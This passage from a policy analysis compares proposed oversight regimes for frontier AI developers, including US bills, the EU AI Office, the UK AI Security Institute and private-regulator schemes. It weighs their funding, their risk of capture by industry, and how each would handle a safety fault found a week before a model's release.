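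The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so an IVO would probably have to judge a company mainly against the company's own framework, which might commit it to very little. The LessWrong analysis called the July version "a visibility bill at heart", though that version also includes an emergency power. Visibility is still useful to officials who do not yet know what to require.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with IVOs doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and pointed to social media as an industry that Congress had wrongly left to regulate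 itself.

Required approval moves the burden of proof to companies, which must wait until officials are satisfied, so officials no longer have to prove a danger in time. As with other licensing, officials could use it to protect incumbents. Those who suspect incumbents of seeking this protection can point to OpenAI's open support for licensing powerful models in 2023, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions.

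**The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company's own staff used it and before its release. The government would write the safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates a framework that reports early signs of this and warns of growing competitive pressure on developers and countries. Under the bill, CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require a certain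 level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would let it ban fully automated AI research.

The bill's three sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy, who said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes". Sara Jacobs, one of the two Democrats, argued that "no industry gets to police itself", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim considers the bill the strongest of the three proposals but criticises its timing, because most of its duties would start only after 18 months. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once.

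Government evaluators would not depend on a company for their next contract, which removes the worst problem with private auditors. But they would work every day beside people who earn far more and might hire them. Rotating evaluators is a partial remedy, already used in nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at each power plant and generally moves them after at most seven years. AI evaluators could rotate much sooner, perhaps every year, although each new evaluator would need time to learn a company's systems.

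### What CAISI can afford

These proposals would cost much more than the government now spends. CAISI has a budget of about $15 million but needs an estimated $84 million. No statute establishes it, so a commerce secretary could close it or change its job. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

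Suppose each government evaluator costs $300,000 a year, including computing and secure offices. CAISI's whole budget of $15 million a year would pay for 50 people, or about eight at each of the six companies in the accord, with nobody left to write standards or check the results. A budget of $84 million would pay for 280, or 46 at each company. The cost per person is invented, but at any realistic figure, $15 million a year would leave SAFE's evaluators relying on the companies for much of their information.

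A regulator that lacks money is easier to capture, even if its staff are honest, because it has to accept the company's own tests or use private auditors it cannot afford to check. This lack of money is the practical argument for IVOs, since developers can pay them. It is also the main danger in using them, since the regulator cannot afford to check their work.

### Brussels and London

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

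Developers assess the risks themselves, and those that signed the code of practice often have to bring in outside evaluators, whom they choose and pay. The Office can repeat their assessments, which makes it much stronger than the American accord, provided it has enough experts.

The Office must also encourage European companies to develop and use AI, so it has a dual mandate. This may matter less than it did for offshore drilling, because most frontier developers are American and a strict decision about one of them would not hurt Europe's own industry. The conflict of interest is much more serious when the Office judges Mistral. American companies could reasonably fear that Europe will be stricter with foreigners.

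The Office's critics are split much as they were over the code of practice. Developers complain of vague and costly duties, while campaigners think companies still do too much of their own checking. The Office's defenders can reply to both that it holds legal powers in reserve and rarely needs to use them against a company that cooperates.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body within the government's science and technology department. It designs its own tests, employs its own testers and has a budget of about £66 million a year, several times CAISI's. It is not a regulator, cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and does not certify models as safe.

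Because the Institute cannot punish companies, they may show it more, and researchers may prefer working there to enforcing rules because they can study new models. The Institute has hired from the leading laboratories and pays its technical staff more than ordinary civil servants earn. But a company can reduce the Institute's access after an unwelcome report, so the Institute has a reason to stay on good terms with companies even though it takes no money from the industry. A law that guaranteed access would remove that reason without giving the Institute power to block releases.

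### Private regulators with a government licence

The idea for IVOs comes from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets", in which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed.

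Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators could pay enough to attract experts and would have a commercial reason to invent better tests. But AI companies would choose their regulator, so they might choose the most lenient. The government could prevent this only if it could tell a good regulator from a bad one.

A government that licenses regulators by their results can judge car regulators by counting crashes. But with catastrophic risks from frontier models, a strict regulator and a careless one may both report no disasters for years before one happens under the careless regulator. Licensing by results is therefore least reliable for the dangers people worry about most, and the government would have to check the regulators' tests directly.

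Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled such markets mathematically and found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because AI companies adjust to how hard the regulators are looking. They recommended paying regulators regularly and taking the money away when they miss something they should have found.

Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Developers could ask a licensed private body to certify them, and in return they could not be sued over certain harms that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball wanted to replace unpredictable lawsuits with clear standards. One objection is that a company with a lenient certifier would have less reason to be careful, and people harmed by such misuse could not sue it for damages.

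### The designs side by side

| Design | Who sets the standards | Who picks and pays the testers | Who can stop a release | Who funds the body | Must it also promote AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord and Super Intelligence Force | Each company | The company | The company, unless officials use other powers | Taxpayers | Yes, in practice |
| FINRA-style SRO | Industry and outside experts, under the SEC | The SRO, probably with industry money | Nobody at first, later the SRO or SEC | Probably industry | Not decided |
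| FRONTIER Act | Mostly each company | Probably the company, from licensed IVOs | Federal government, in serious cases | Taxpayers | Its parent department does |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Probably the company, from licensed IVOs | Federal regulator | Taxpayers | Its parent department does |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal regulator | Government | Commerce secretary | Taxpayers | Its parent department does |
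| EU AI Office | EU law and an expert code | Usually the company, though the Office can run its own tests | European Commission | EU budget | Yes, for European AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | No binding standards | Government | Nobody at the Institute | Taxpayers | Its parent department does |
| Hadfield and Clark | Government sets results, private regulators set methods | The company | Private regulator | Fees from AI companies | No |
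| Ball | Licensed private bodies | The company | Nobody, but the company loses legal protection | Fees from AI companies | No |

The entries for FRONTIER and MONITOR assume that developers hire their own IVO, as they would hire a financial auditor. Congress could change that with one sentence requiring the regulator to assign IVOs and pay them from a common fund.

None of the designs easily solves the revolving-door problem. The American cooling-off rule covers senior federal officials, so it would apply to some of SAFE's evaluators but to nobody at an SRO or an IVO. A private tester could join a developer the week after approving its model unless the law or the licence forbade it.

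### A serious fault, a week before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in seven days. The auditor, which the company chose and pays, finds that a simple trick makes the model write working attacks on hospital computers. Fixing the fault will take three weeks.

The auditor must first decide whether to report the fault. It makes $1 million a year in profit from this client, and reporting the fault carries a 50% chance of losing the next five years of work, an expected loss of $2.5 million. If the auditor keeps quiet and the fault comes out, it loses a licence worth $10 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected loss from keeping quiet is $2 million, so an auditor that cared only about money would keep quiet. It would report the fault if the chance of being caught were above 25%, and random repeat tests could raise the chance to that level.

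The accord involves no licence that could be revoked, so only reputation is at stake. If the auditor does report the fault, it tells the company's safety team, and the company decides whether to delay the release. The Force wants reports of ways around a model's safeguards, but it would depend on the company to provide them. The board committee might not meet until long after the release.

Under Hassabis's plan, an SRO could already have had the model for about three weeks, so its own testers might have found the fault first. While the scheme was voluntary, the company could still release the model. Once it became compulsory, the SRO could hold the model back, and the company's rivals might influence that decision. The rivals would gain from a delay, but they would also know that the SRO would review their own models next.

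FRONTIER's yearly audit might miss this fault because of its timing. If the IVO did find it, the regulator would need to act within a week and show that the danger was serious enough for an emergency order. Intervening would be easier under MONITOR, because the company could not release without approval and officials could wait for the fix. But a bad report would hurt the company more, giving it more reason to punish the auditor who wrote it. MONITOR therefore needs independent selection of testers even more than FRONTIER does.

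SAFE relies least on this auditor. Government evaluators would have tested the model before the company's own staff began using it, perhaps months earlier, and the commerce secretary could block it. But during the bill's first 18 months, only the emergency power would apply, and officials might never learn of the fault.

In Europe, a company that followed the code would have to deal with the risk before release and explain to the AI Office how it had done so. If it released the faulty model anyway, the Commission could order the model off the market and fine the company, but a week is very little time for a formal procedure. Britain's Institute could act only if the company shared the model, in which case it could confirm the fault and help fix it.

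In Hadfield and Clark's system, the auditor would be the regulator and could block the model's release. The company might then look for a more lenient regulator, so the government would have to forbid switching during a review. In Ball's version, the company could release the model without a certificate and accept the risk of being taken to court.

### Which designs would slow development

Whether a formal oversight body would speed up AI releases depends partly on what it is compared with. The United States already had informal reviews in 2026, so a formal body could add rules and still make releases faster than they had become that summer.

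| Design | More likely to slow or speed development? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accord | Almost no effect, or slightly faster | Companies keep control, and the pledges may put off a stricter law |
| FINRA-style SRO | Slower than no review, but perhaps faster than the reviews of 2026 | Up to 30 days' wait, on a schedule companies can plan for |
| FRONTIER Act | Slightly slower | Audits and reports take staff time, but rarely stop work |
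| MONITOR Act | Slower releases, with less effect on research | Companies must wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Slower, by the most | Tests come before internal use, and CAISI could limit growth in capabilities |
| EU AI Office | Slightly slower, mainly in Europe | Companies can release elsewhere first |
| UK AI Security Institute | Almost no effect | It cannot delay a model |
| Hadfield and Clark | Slightly slower | Companies must satisfy a regulator, though they can choose a quick one |
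| Ball | Slightly faster | Less risk of being sued |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and the one about SAFE is the firmest. Most of the other designs apply when a model is released, and by then the company can already use it in its own research. SAFE's evaluators would act before that point, and its limits on growth could slow the research directly. The bill would permit those limits without setting them, so the size of the effect would depend on CAISI.

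The 18-month wait could briefly have the opposite effect. If Congress passed SAFE in the spring of 2027, most of its duties would begin in the autumn of 2028. A company that expected strict limits would have reason to finish its most ambitious training runs before then. Congress could reduce that rush by applying the tests to all models still in use when the duties began, including those trained earlier.
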